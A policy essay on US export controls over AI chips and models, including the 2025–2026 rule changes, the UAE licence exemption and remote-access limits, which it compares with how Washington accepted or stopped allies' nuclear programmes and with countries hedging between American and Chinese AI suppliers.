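BIS expressed the caps in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the default country cap as 790 million units. That equals about 50,000 H100 chips, the figure in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The table uses the White House limits and assumes, as before, that chips achieve 40 percent of their maximum speed in training.

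| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Limit in H100s | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small order, no licence needed | 1,700 | 4.7 years | 47 years |
| All buyers without trusted status | 50,000 | 58 days | 19 months |
| The same buyers, if their government signed an agreement with Washington | 100,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| One trusted national company, over two years | 320,000 | 9 days | 90 days |

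The default cap on chips would have let a country train a model above California's threshold for a frontier model, but a training run ten times larger would have taken too long to be practical. To double the cap, the country's government had to align its export controls, technology security and clean-energy efforts with those of the United States.

According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a trusted company's chips would not have counted against the national cap, and a company from any country outside the embargoed group and Macau could apply for that status. It would have had to satisfy Washington about its owners, staff, suppliers and computer security. An Indian company that accepted this scrutiny could have bought enough chips for a very large training run. The Framework therefore depended less on keeping the middle tier small than on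 requiring anyone who wanted to grow to accept inspection.

Trusted American cloud companies also had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, with no more than a quarter outside top-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company with the equivalent of 2 million H100s could have placed up to 140,000 in the United Arab Emirates.

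The best argument for such limits rests on commercial incentives. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that cloud companies build where power is cheap and permits are quick, whether or not the host government is a reliable partner. The estimates of construction times support this, since they are slightly shorter for the Emirates than for the United States. Without limits, a large share of the world's AI compute could end up in places where Washington has little authority in a crisis.

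The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) objected that the rule would let a small group of countries dominate the rest, and predicted that it would have the opposite of its intended effect. This seems right about motives, because a country placed in the second tier has a new reason to look for other suppliers, though it may not find any.

### From caps to deals

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Framework, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that BIS promised a replacement. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS also warned that foreign companies that trained models for Chinese weapons programmes could go on an American blacklist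 even if they had broken no export rule.

For the next eighteen months the regulations still required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, but BIS enforced this only for certain countries and for Chinese-owned companies anywhere. India and Israel were not among those countries, so dropping the Framework removed the caps they had faced.

The administration now wanted to export more. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, cloud services and models, and that autumn the Commerce Department asked for public comments on it by 28 November (Federal Register, 2025). In December the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration by the United States and several partners on securing the AI supply chain. Neither set a general cap on how many chips a partner could buy.

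BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased one restriction on China by moving sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. France's Mistral had trained its largest model on H200s a few weeks earlier. If Washington allowed sales of such chips to its main rival, it would struggle to justify denying them to a partner.

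### The Gulf licences

American caution about the Gulf goes back to the Biden administration. It expanded its limits on exports of top-end chips to China to cover some Middle Eastern countries, but also approved a major deal between Microsoft and G42 (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In the May 2025 agreement, the Emirates agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. That November, the United States approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, subject to security and reporting requirements.

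In July 2026 BIS went much further for the Emirates. The legal text, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), allows three groups to receive advanced chips there without a licence, and sets no limit on the quantity:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

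The company that receives the chips and every end user must be on the list. Other companies can apply to join, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. MGX, the Emirati fund investing in French data centres, is not on the list, but BIS intends to look favourably on licence applications that involve it.

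Under an unusual condition, G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval. The rule does not define what becoming American involves. If G42 does so, the Emirates' leading AI company will no longer be Emirati, at least on paper, and Washington will have dealt with a possible entrant by absorbing its main company. If G42 refuses and BIS rejects its new application, the company will keep its existing chips but need a licence for more.

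The exemption for government agencies has no expiry date, but it excludes state-owned companies and government contractors. An Emirati ministry could therefore buy enough chips for a frontier training run, provided it did not hand them to a company such as G42 after that company's approval had lapsed. The ministry would probably struggle to find the staff to do the training itself.

BIS has an export control officer in the Emirates who works with local authorities to look for illegal resale. It can also punish prohibited uses under separate rules that still apply. But it expects about fifty fewer licence applications a year across all types of goods, so it loses some chances to question buyers before shipment.

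Saudi Arabia has no such exemption. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that no other Middle Eastern state has the Emirates' new status. A licence covers a particular buyer and quantity, so HUMAIN has to apply to Washington again each time it wants to expand. This gives the United States more regular leverage over HUMAIN than over the Emirati government, although the Emirates have far more ambitious plans.

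### The rules in late 2026

BIS finally deleted most of the Diffusion Framework from its regulations in November 2026. The same rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers them likely places for chips to be diverted. (The text calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.)

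| Who wants advanced chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Companies in France, Japan, South Korea, India or Israel | Generally no |
| The Emirati government | No |
| G42 and Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Other Emirati companies | Yes, unless BIS approves them |
| Saudi companies | Yes |
| Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless the company is American and the seller reports the sale |
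| Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Yes |
| Any data centre renting a large amount of compute to Chinese companies | Yes |

Most of the likely entrants can therefore buy all the chips they can afford. But the commerce secretary can add any other country to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The rule also lists possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system.

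Singapore was one of the first members of Pax Silica, an American partnership, but it still faced new restrictions less than a year after joining. In 2025, Egan recommended that Washington use a tailored partnership to bring Brazil closer. Sixteen months later, BIS classed Brazil as a diversion risk.

### Checking where chips are and who uses them

Smuggling is one reason for these changes. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore into the possible diversion of Nvidia chips. An officer can count the chips in a data centre but cannot visit every warehouse between the factory and the final buyer.

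Chips could help by proving roughly where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Abu Dhabi within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, roughly 6,000 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 60 milliseconds. A slow answer does not show that the chip is far away, since a bad connection also causes delays. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in a device near the server.

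Even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chip. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Abu Dhabi over the internet. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that Chinese-owned companies needed a licence to receive chips outside China, but renting remained a gap. BIS (2026) presents the November rule as aligning controls on remote use with those on physical shipments.

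The rule applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is only about 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A data centre already above the limit has 90 days to get a licence. Operators therefore have to find out who owns their customers, so both they and Washington will learn much more about who uses large clusters.

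The limit does not apply to French, Indian or Emirati customers. A middle power without enough chips of its own can still rent them abroad, as long as the provider is willing to keep renting them out.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Washington had far more immediate control over models than over chips. Its order ending foreign access to Mythos came less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended that access to fifteen partner countries. The order also covered Fable, the more limited public version. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the order was issued on 12 June under the Commerce Department's export-control powers, and the models returned on 1 July.

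Winter-Levy and his co-authors describe the order as covering all foreign access, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that trusted partners received exemptions, though they may be describing a later stage. OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Washington later lifted that restriction too. The Emirates got their exemption for chips nine days after Anthropic's models returned.

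Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the Diffusion Framework had controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The framework exempted models whose weights anyone could download. The control was meant to stop copies from reaching untrusted buyers. But most of Anthropic's foreign customers never had a copy, because they sent their requests to computers that Anthropic controlled. Washington's June restriction therefore applied to the use of a model that had stayed in American hands.

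Refusing a country chips affects what it can train a year or two later, while cutting off its access to a model takes effect the same day and also prevents distillation. But a country does not need Mythos to train its own model, so the cut-off did little to prevent entry directly and mainly affected what governments expected to happen next time.

Foreign governments also have no published list of the models they will be able to use. BIS removed the Framework's unenforced control on weights in November, and the June executive order called only for voluntary government access to top models before their release. Lawfare's analysis nevertheless describes the result as a licensing system in practice. A government that wants to keep its access can promise to cooperate but cannot find out exactly which conditions it must meet.

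### Does controlling access prevent entry?

Chip controls can delay an entrant that starts with few chips, especially one trying to build a very large cluster. A hundred thousand chips are hard to smuggle and harder to hide once they are in use. They also need spare parts, software updates and eventually replacement. Saudi Arabia could not secretly use smuggled chips to build a cluster that rivals the leading American ones.

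Controlling access to chips is much less effective once they have arrived. If Nvidia delivers all the Blackwells it has promised South Korea, the country would have enough for a training run of 10^27 operations even if the United States later refused to supply more. The United States would have to object early, when it knew least about what South Korea intended to train. Sabotage has the same problem, but a mistaken refusal does much less damage than a mistaken attack and is easier to correct.

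A fixed cap also weakens as training methods improve. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) models how, after someone has demonstrated a new capability, the cost of reproducing it falls and more actors find it worth acquiring. This widens the gap between the number of actors who want it and the number the authorities will tolerate. For example, if costs fall threefold a year, a capability that costs $1 billion to reproduce today will cost about $110 million in two years and $12 million in four. At $12 million, many countries could afford to reproduce it, using chips they already had for other purposes.

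Sytsma is concerned with untrustworthy actors, which most middle powers are not. But the same arithmetic applies to middle powers, so Washington would have to tighten a cap every year to keep a given capability out of their reach. In its guidance on the Diffusion Framework, BIS gave no allocations for later years, partly because the industry was changing too quickly.

Refusal also gives countries a reason to find other suppliers. Chinese chips are the obvious substitute, though their supply is limited. Egan reports that China is investing close to $100 billion in chip production through one state fund, and that even close American allies have called for computing power from outside the United States. A customer that moves to a Chinese supplier no longer needs BIS licences, so Washington loses leverage and information.

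Egan proposes instead to keep the most powerful clusters in the United States and its closest allies while selling everyone else enough compute for ordinary uses. She also wants to help partners get useful AI applications, so they feel less need for frontier clusters of their own. This approach deals with the economic motive better than a cap does.

It is hard to keep compute sold for ordinary use below the level needed for frontier models. If the Emirates imported 500,000 Blackwell chips in a year, they would add about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, nearly three-quarters of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. American companies would operate many of these chips, which is a real safeguard in peacetime. But the safety of widespread sales on this scale would depend on who controls the chips, because there would be enough of them for a very large training run.

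Selling widely also depends on customers believing that sales and access will continue. The June cut-off gave them reason to doubt this. A government that doubts its foreign access will last is harder to deter from building its own AI, even if chip controls make that project more likely to fail.

Caps are therefore most useful against a state that has few chips and no close partnership to lose, while wide sales suit a partner that mainly wants dependable AI. France and South Korea are harder cases because they can already buy chips without a licence. To stop either of them, the commerce secretary would have to add a treaty ally to a list of diversion risks before the chips arrived.

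## When great powers accept an outsider's programme

A government that will not sabotage an ally's data centre or stop its chip deliveries may have to accept the ally's AI model. The United States has faced this choice with nuclear weapons and came to accept several programmes it had tried to prevent. A great power accepts an outsider's programme when it stops trying to end it, even though it could still make the programme much more costly and may still disapprove of it.

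Acceptance can mean active help, as when Washington agreed in 1962 to sell Britain missiles. In 1969 Washington silently tolerated Israel's bomb on condition that Israel kept it hidden. India received something close to formal recognition in 2008, after three decades of penalties. But Washington stopped the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes in the 1970s, although both were also its allies.

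### Britain took American missiles and France refused them

Soon after the Second World War, the United States cut off the nuclear cooperation it had promised Britain, its wartime partner (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023, *The End of Inhibition*). Britain carried on alone and tested a bomb in 1952. Miller finds that the United States made little effort to prevent this. In 1958 the two countries resumed sharing weapon designs.

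By 1962 Britain had warheads but needed a better way to deliver them. It had planned to buy Skybolt, an American missile launched from bombers, but Washington now intended to cancel it. At Nassau that December, President Kennedy offered Prime Minister Harold Macmillan the submarine-launched Polaris missile instead. Under the terms set out in Hansard (1963), the record of the British parliament, Britain would build the submarines, assign them to NATO, and use them only to defend the alliance, except where the British government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake.

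The Spectator (1962) thought this arrangement was bound to break down. If Washington judged when supreme interests were at stake, Britain had given up its independent force. If London did, assigning the submarines to NATO changed very little. The agreed text leaves the decision to London, so Britain kept formal control of its force, although it now relied on the United States for the missiles.

Kennedy offered France Polaris on similar terms. On 29 December he invited the French ambassador, Hervé Alphand, to lunch on his yacht at Palm Beach. Alphand reported that one of Kennedy's aims was to help both countries acquire an effective nuclear force (*Letter from Hervé Alphand to Maurice Couve de Murville*, 1962). President de Gaulle turned the offer down at a press conference on 14 January 1963. He pointed out that France had neither the submarines to carry Polaris nor the warheads to fit it.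 He also rejected the shared NATO nuclear force attached to the offer, as well as Britain's entry into the European Economic Community (Steininger, *Grossbritannien und de Gaulle*, 1996).

France kept its nuclear programme after rejecting the conditions set at Nassau. Miller finds that Washington only ever used inducements with France, including an earlier offer to station American nuclear weapons there, and never made a serious threat. France built its own missiles and submarines, more slowly than Britain got Polaris. In 2016 NATO explicitly recognised that the two countries' "separate centers" of decision help deterrence. Hoell notes that British and French officials had argued this for decades. Accepting the Nassau conditions was therefore necessary to get American help, but not for Washington to tolerate the French bomb.

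### Israel kept its bomb out of sight

In 1960 American officials discovered that Israel was building a reactor at Dimona with French help. From April 1963 Kennedy insisted that Israel let Americans visit the reactor twice a year. In July he warned the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that American support "could be seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about Israel's nuclear work. The National Security Archive's *The Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange* calls these demands unprecedented, because the United States had not helped to build Dimona and Israel had broken no agreement.

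The visits went ahead, but Israel restricted what the Americans could see. In late 1968 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, tried to make the sale of Phantom fighter jets conditional on Israel's joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel had long promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Warnke wanted this to mean that Israel would not possess any, but Ambassador Yitzhak Rabin rejected that interpretation.

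By the time Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, Israel had had a nuclear device for more than a year. The National Security Archive's *Don't Like That Israel Has the Bomb?* describes the secret debate among his officials. The State Department wanted to try persuasion first and get tougher if Israel did not respond, while the Pentagon wanted to press harder from the start. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, warned that failing to use American leverage would "involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, suggested in a memorandum that Washington's real aim might be to keep Israel's bomb from becoming "an established international fact". He thought the weapons would not disturb the region as long as they stayed secret.

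Nixon declined to use the jets as leverage. National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) reconstructs what followed:

1. On 29 July 1969, Packard and a State Department colleague asked Rabin what Israel's promise meant, whether it would sign the treaty and what it planned to do about missiles. He gave no answers.
2. On 26 September, Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir. No written record of their conversation is available, but later documents suggest that she promised not to test a bomb, declare one or let it become visible.
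3. On 7 October, Rabin replied that Israel would not become a nuclear power, would decide about the treaty after its election, and would not deploy strategic missiles before 1972.
4. In February 1970, he told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to sign the treaty.
5. The White House then ended the visits to Dimona. Lower-level officials did not know this, and one of them was still trying to arrange another visit in June.

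Israel kept its weapons and its jets, and the United States avoided a confrontation that might have forced Arab governments and the Soviet Union to respond. But the United States gave up its inspections and had to help keep the secret. In 1975 the State Department would not tell Congress it was certain that Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced.

### India waited thirty-four years

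India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied with almost no inspections. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries began to coordinate their controls. In 1978 the US Congress barred exports of nuclear fuel to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. The law cut off American fuel for a US-built power station near Mumbai, though France later took over the supply.

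When India tested again in May 1998, this time declaring itself a nuclear power, the United States stopped most economic aid, banned arms sales and opposed international loans to India. It began easing these sanctions within months and lifted most of the rest in September 2001. India's economy was large and fairly self-sufficient, so the sanctions never hurt enough to make the government reconsider.

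Miller and Scheinman argued in *Israel, India, and Pakistan* that these three countries were very unlikely to disarm and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that governments should instead bring them further into the system of controls. The Bush administration did this with India, which it also saw as a counterweight to China. In July 2005 it offered civilian nuclear trade if India separated its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent inspection and to continue its pause in testing. Congress changed the law in 2006, the nuclear-exporting countries granted India an exemption in September 2008, and the two governments signed the final agreement that October.

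India did not become a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, which reserves that status for countries that tested before 1967. In practice it got most of the benefits, because it could buy foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and eight uninspected reactors. Outside inspectors saw more of India's nuclear industry after the agreement than before, the opposite of what happened at Dimona.

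American acceptance of Pakistan's programme was less settled, lasting only about as long as the United States needed Pakistan's help. Washington cut off aid in 1979 because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, said that Washington still objected to the programme but would "set that aside for the time being" (quoted by Hal Brands in *Article Review Forum 68*, Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). The Reagan administration waived the sanctions and sent large amounts of aid. By the end of the decade, Pakistan had assembled a bomb and the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. Washington cut off aid again in 1990.

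### South Korea and Taiwan gave way

South Korea's nuclear weapons programme began with doubts about American protection. In 1970 Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there, and President Park Chung-hee secretly started work on a bomb. American officials put the evidence together in late 1974, as Burr (2017) describes in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*. Park had told Korean journalists that he wanted bombs by 1977, and his government was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France.

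The United States approached the suppliers as well as the South Korean government. Canada, which was selling reactors to South Korea, made ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a condition of the sale, and Park ratified it in April 1975. A French official said that there was little money in reprocessing plants and that France would not object to a cancellation if somebody compensated the manufacturer.

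In September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, refused to cancel the plant and pointed out that Japan was doing the same. A month later the South Korean ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to matter. An American official replied that in a year it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador called this "devastating" and admitted that Seoul might have to give way. According to a CIA chronology described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, the French talks ended in January 1976 and South Korea suspended its weapons programme that December.

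Kissinger was too optimistic when he agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow" to South Korea's nuclear programme, an exchange reported in History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) reports that parts of the programme survived until Chun Doo-hwan seized power in 1980 and scrapped them because he needed American support. The following year the Reagan administration promised to keep its troop levels in South Korea, which addressed the fear of American withdrawal that had led Seoul to start the programme.

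Taiwan took longer. *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007) describes a series of promises followed by new suspicions. In 1976 Taiwan pledged to do no more work on reprocessing. In January 1977 inspectors found signs that officials had hidden an exit from a reactor's fuel pond, through which someone could have removed spent fuel. Washington demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor and gave its own embassy a draft of the reply it expected from Premier Chiang Ching-kuo. He accepted the main demands. In 1978 another team found signs of secret uranium enrichment. Chiang complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but he promised again not to build a bomb. Another dispute over reprocessing followed in 1988.

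The United States had to keep looking and asking for more than a decade, even with a government that depended on it for survival.

### Sanctions, and bargaining after prevention fails

These cases suggest that threats work better before a programme is well established. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) reaches the same conclusion about economic and political sanctions. Since Congress made the threat believable in the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way, but they have deterred other governments from starting.

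Much of this success is invisible. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb. The eight that depend heavily on American trade never begin. The other two, which depend on it very little, begin, suffer sanctions and finish. Anyone counting the sanctions Washington imposed would find two failures and no successes, although the threat had prevented eight programmes.

South Korea and Taiwan stopped nuclear weapons programmes they had already started, but they faced more than economic sanctions. Both feared losing American protection, and the United States threatened to downgrade the security relationship, as it had with West Germany. Miller argues that the United States succeeded in all three cases because it made stopping the spread of nuclear weapons a priority. With Pakistan, the United States undermined its own threats by waiving sanctions, and it never offered the stronger security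 guarantee that Pakistan wanted.

Dependence can also come from the technology itself. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), countries with nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Their reactors attract monitoring and give them more to lose from sanctions.

A great power that fails to stop a nuclear programme can still bargain over its limits. Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, studied Israel, South Africa and Pakistan and found that the United States tried to stop all three. When that failed, it made deals to prevent the three countries from testing, announcing their capability, assembling weapons or passing nuclear materials to others. South Africa did not reveal its bombs until it had dismantled them.

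The reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald's forum mostly accept this account but think it makes American policy look too consistent. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian in Rome, argues that the United States put Cold War strategy first whenever it clashed with preventing proliferation. Pakistan's case supports his view. Washington obtained some restraint from Pakistan, but Pakistan still assembled a bomb and tested in 1998.

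### What separated the stopped from the accepted

Four things seem to have mattered: how much the country depended on Washington, how far its programme had gone, how useful it was against a rival, and how discreet it was. The table gives rough judgements for the time of Washington's main decision.

| Country | Dependence on Washington | Progress | Usefulness against a rival | Visibility | Outcome |
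|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1962 | High | Tested in 1952 | High | Open | Helped |
| France, 1963 | Moderate | Tested in 1960 | High | Open | Tolerated |
| Israel, 1969 | High | Had a device | Moderate | Hidden | Tolerated on conditions |
| India, 2005–08 | Low | Tested in 1974 and 1998 | High, against China | Open | Largely recognised |
| Pakistan, 1980s | High | Some years from a bomb | Very high | Hidden | Tolerated for a decade |
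| South Korea, 1975–76 | Very high | No reprocessing plant | High | Hidden | Stopped |
| Taiwan, 1976–78 | Very high | Early research | Falling | Hidden | Stopped |

Dependence is the best explanation for the two programmes that were stopped. Yet Israel needed American aircraft and Pakistan needed American money, and Washington tolerated both programmes. A patron can stop a dependent state only if it is willing to use that dependence, and Nixon was not willing to use Israel's. Six years earlier, Kennedy had threatened Israel's whole relationship with the United States over inspection visits alone, so American willingness to apply pressure depended on the president as well as on the circumstances.

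A country that already has a bomb is hard to stop, because threats must make it give up something it has. This explains fairly well why great powers accepted the programmes of Britain, France, Israel and India. It does not explain their acceptance of Pakistan's, because Pakistan was still some years from a bomb when Washington waived sanctions on it. India's case also shows that having a bomb does not guarantee quick acceptance.

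The United States accepted Pakistan's nuclear programme because Pakistan was useful to it, and usefulness probably helped India in 2005. But West Germany was at least as important to the United States as Pakistan, and Washington told it that an independent arsenal was incompatible with the alliance. The United States also opposed South Korea's programme, although South Korea had sent troops to fight in Vietnam. The difference may be that Pakistan could withhold a route into Afghanistan, which Washington urgently needed. South Korea and West Germany were useful mainly because they defended themselves, which they would have had to do anyway.

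Discretion made Israel's nuclear programme much easier to tolerate, but South Korea and Taiwan also hid their programmes and still had to give them up. Burr suggests that secrecy helped Washington stop Taiwan, because Chiang could back down without worrying about public opinion. Discretion therefore makes it easier to reach a deal, whether to accept a programme or to end it.

Seven cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered, especially since the factors overlap. The closest thing to a rule is that Washington stopped a programme when it acted early, had something the country could not do without, and needed nothing urgent from that country.

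### Which AI entrants would Washington accept?

None of these nuclear historians discusses AI, so applying their cases to it is inference. Robichaud and others have compared the two technologies, but their comparisons concern scarce materials and latency and do not cover great powers' acceptance of an outsider's programme.

Washington disliked even its allies' nuclear bombs, but there is no public sign that it has asked any middle power to stop training AI models. Most national AI projects therefore already have a kind of acceptance by default. Washington would face a real decision if an entrant approached a level of capability it considered dangerous.

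The United Arab Emirates most resembles Britain at Nassau, since it provides the site and the money and gets American technology on American terms. But Britain could use its missiles on its own judgement in an emergency, whereas the Emirates' access to chips depends on a regulation that Washington can rewrite.

France is again trying to build a strategic technology of its own, this time AI, through Mistral. Its position is weaker than it was under de Gaulle, because French engineers could make plutonium at home, whereas Mistral has to buy Nvidia's chips. Still, Washington has never seriously threatened France over its nuclear weapons, so a threat over a language model is hard to imagine.

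India is useful to the United States against China, as it was in 2005, and has little reason to expect lengthy sanctions for building a model well behind the frontier. Israel's emphasis on specialised military systems would suit a quiet understanding with Washington like the one over its nuclear weapons.

South Korea is the hardest to predict. It depends on the United States for both protection and AI processors, a combination like the one that made it give way in the 1970s. But Washington now needs South Korea's memory chips, and Seoul has been able to ask for more in return for restraint. In April 2023 the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear planning and more visible deployments, while Seoul only reaffirmed existing commitments. Anderson and colleagues describe this as Washington having to "pay more" to keep South Korea non-nuclear.

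They expect such bargains to get harder in general because countries have more alternatives. When Washington negotiated a nuclear agreement with Vietnam in 2014, it had to settle for a non-binding statement that Vietnam would not enrich uranium, since Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions. In 1975 the United States needed only two other suppliers to help block South Korea's reprocessing plant. It could perhaps organise the makers of advanced chips in the same way, but no supplier can withdraw an open model that a government has already downloaded.

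Rivalry with China also makes acceptance more likely. Eight countries besides the United States and the Soviet Union have built nuclear weapons, and Miller counts five that did so when the great powers were competing intensely and gave less attention to stopping others. If Washington wants allies on its side in AI, it will be reluctant to quarrel with them over their models. But Beijing might object to an Indian or South Korean model because Washington was comfortable with it.

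Every exception also helps the next country argue for one. Lho cited Japan's plant when he defended South Korea's, and a Saudi minister could cite the Emirates' data centres. An exception for one AI entrant could therefore weaken the threat meant to deter others from starting. Miller's work on sanctions suggests that threats are most effective at that stage.

### Can a national AI model be discreet?

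Israel's bargain depended on the bomb's ability to deter an enemy without anyone using, testing or admitting to it. But an AI model can't treat patients or write software unless someone uses it, so a government that wants economic returns has to offer its model to users. If it wants prestige, it has to announce the model.

A government could still disclose that it has a model without revealing what the model can do. A developer can withhold its most dangerous system while selling a weaker one, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Intelligence services don't need to publish anything. The conditions that Rabinowitz and Miller identify in nuclear deals might apply to AI roughly as follows.

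| Condition in nuclear deals | Possible equivalent in AI | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| No test | No public demonstration of dangerous abilities | Yes, but private tests would stay hidden |
| No declaration | No official claims about offensive uses | Yes |
| No assembled weapons | No adapting the model for cyberattack | Hardly at all |
| No transfer | No release of the weights and no sales to rivals | Yes for public releases, less so for secret copies |

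The ban on transfers looks the most valuable, because a French model that only France can run adds one possible attacker, while one that anybody can download may add thousands. France would give up little by keeping its most capable model closed, although Mistral, which built its reputation on open models, might disagree.

Staying silent about an outsider's programme is riskier with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Washington could no longer see inside Dimona after 1970, but it could reasonably assume that Israel would look after its own weapons. With AI, part of the danger is that a developer may lose control of its system without realising it, and a great power that had agreed not to look could not measure that risk.

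The Indian agreement is a better template in this respect, because India opened reactors to inspection in return for acceptance of its nuclear programme. An AI version might let an entrant keep a closed military cluster if it opened its larger civilian ones to outside checks. India could list each reactor as civilian or military because each stood in a known place and did one job. But an AI model trained in an inspected data centre can be carried to a secret one on a few disks, so inspectors would need to know what each large training run had produced as well as where it took place.

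## Choosing between American and Chinese AI technology

A country that doubts the United States will accept its AI programme can also buy from China, so that pressure from Washington does less damage. Chatham House calls this hedging, which it describes as combining technology from several foreign suppliers and building at home only where independence is essential. Hedging differs from alignment, which means committing to one superpower's technology in return for better access, security and lower costs, and from self-reliance, which means making the technology at home. It also differs from neutrality, which is a diplomatic position, because a neutral country may still buy everything from one supplier.

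### Hedging one layer at a time

The technology stack has four main layers: chips, cloud services that rent out computing power, models, and the applications that use them, such as a hospital's record system. A country can hedge at one layer while depending on a single supplier at another.

| Layer | American and Chinese examples | What the supplier can withdraw later | How easy it is to use both |
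|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, Huawei | New deliveries, parts and software updates | Hard, since each needs its own software |
| Cloud | Microsoft, Huawei Cloud | Everything, the same day | Moderate, since data has to move |
| Models run by the supplier | Claude, DeepSeek's own service | Everything, the same day | Fairly easy |
| Downloaded open models | Llama, Qwen | Only future versions | Easy |
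| Applications | Office or hospital software | Updates and support | Depends on the models they can use |

The clearest example of a mixture is running a Chinese open model on American chips. South Korea has ordered its advanced processors from Nvidia, but many of its developers start from Alibaba's Qwen models. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports a Korean think tank's study of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January and August 2026 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing open models. Of these, 49.3 percent built on Chinese models, 35.9 percent on American ones and 14.9 percent on Korean ones. The Chinese share was 1.2 percent in 2023. Ma writes for a Chinese state newspaper, but the figures come from the Korean study. The study counts every release equally, whether it is a student's experiment or a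 model that a bank relies on.

Global download figures show a similar pattern. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. These totals may include users in China, and automated systems often download the same file repeatedly, so the Korean study is better evidence of foreign adoption.

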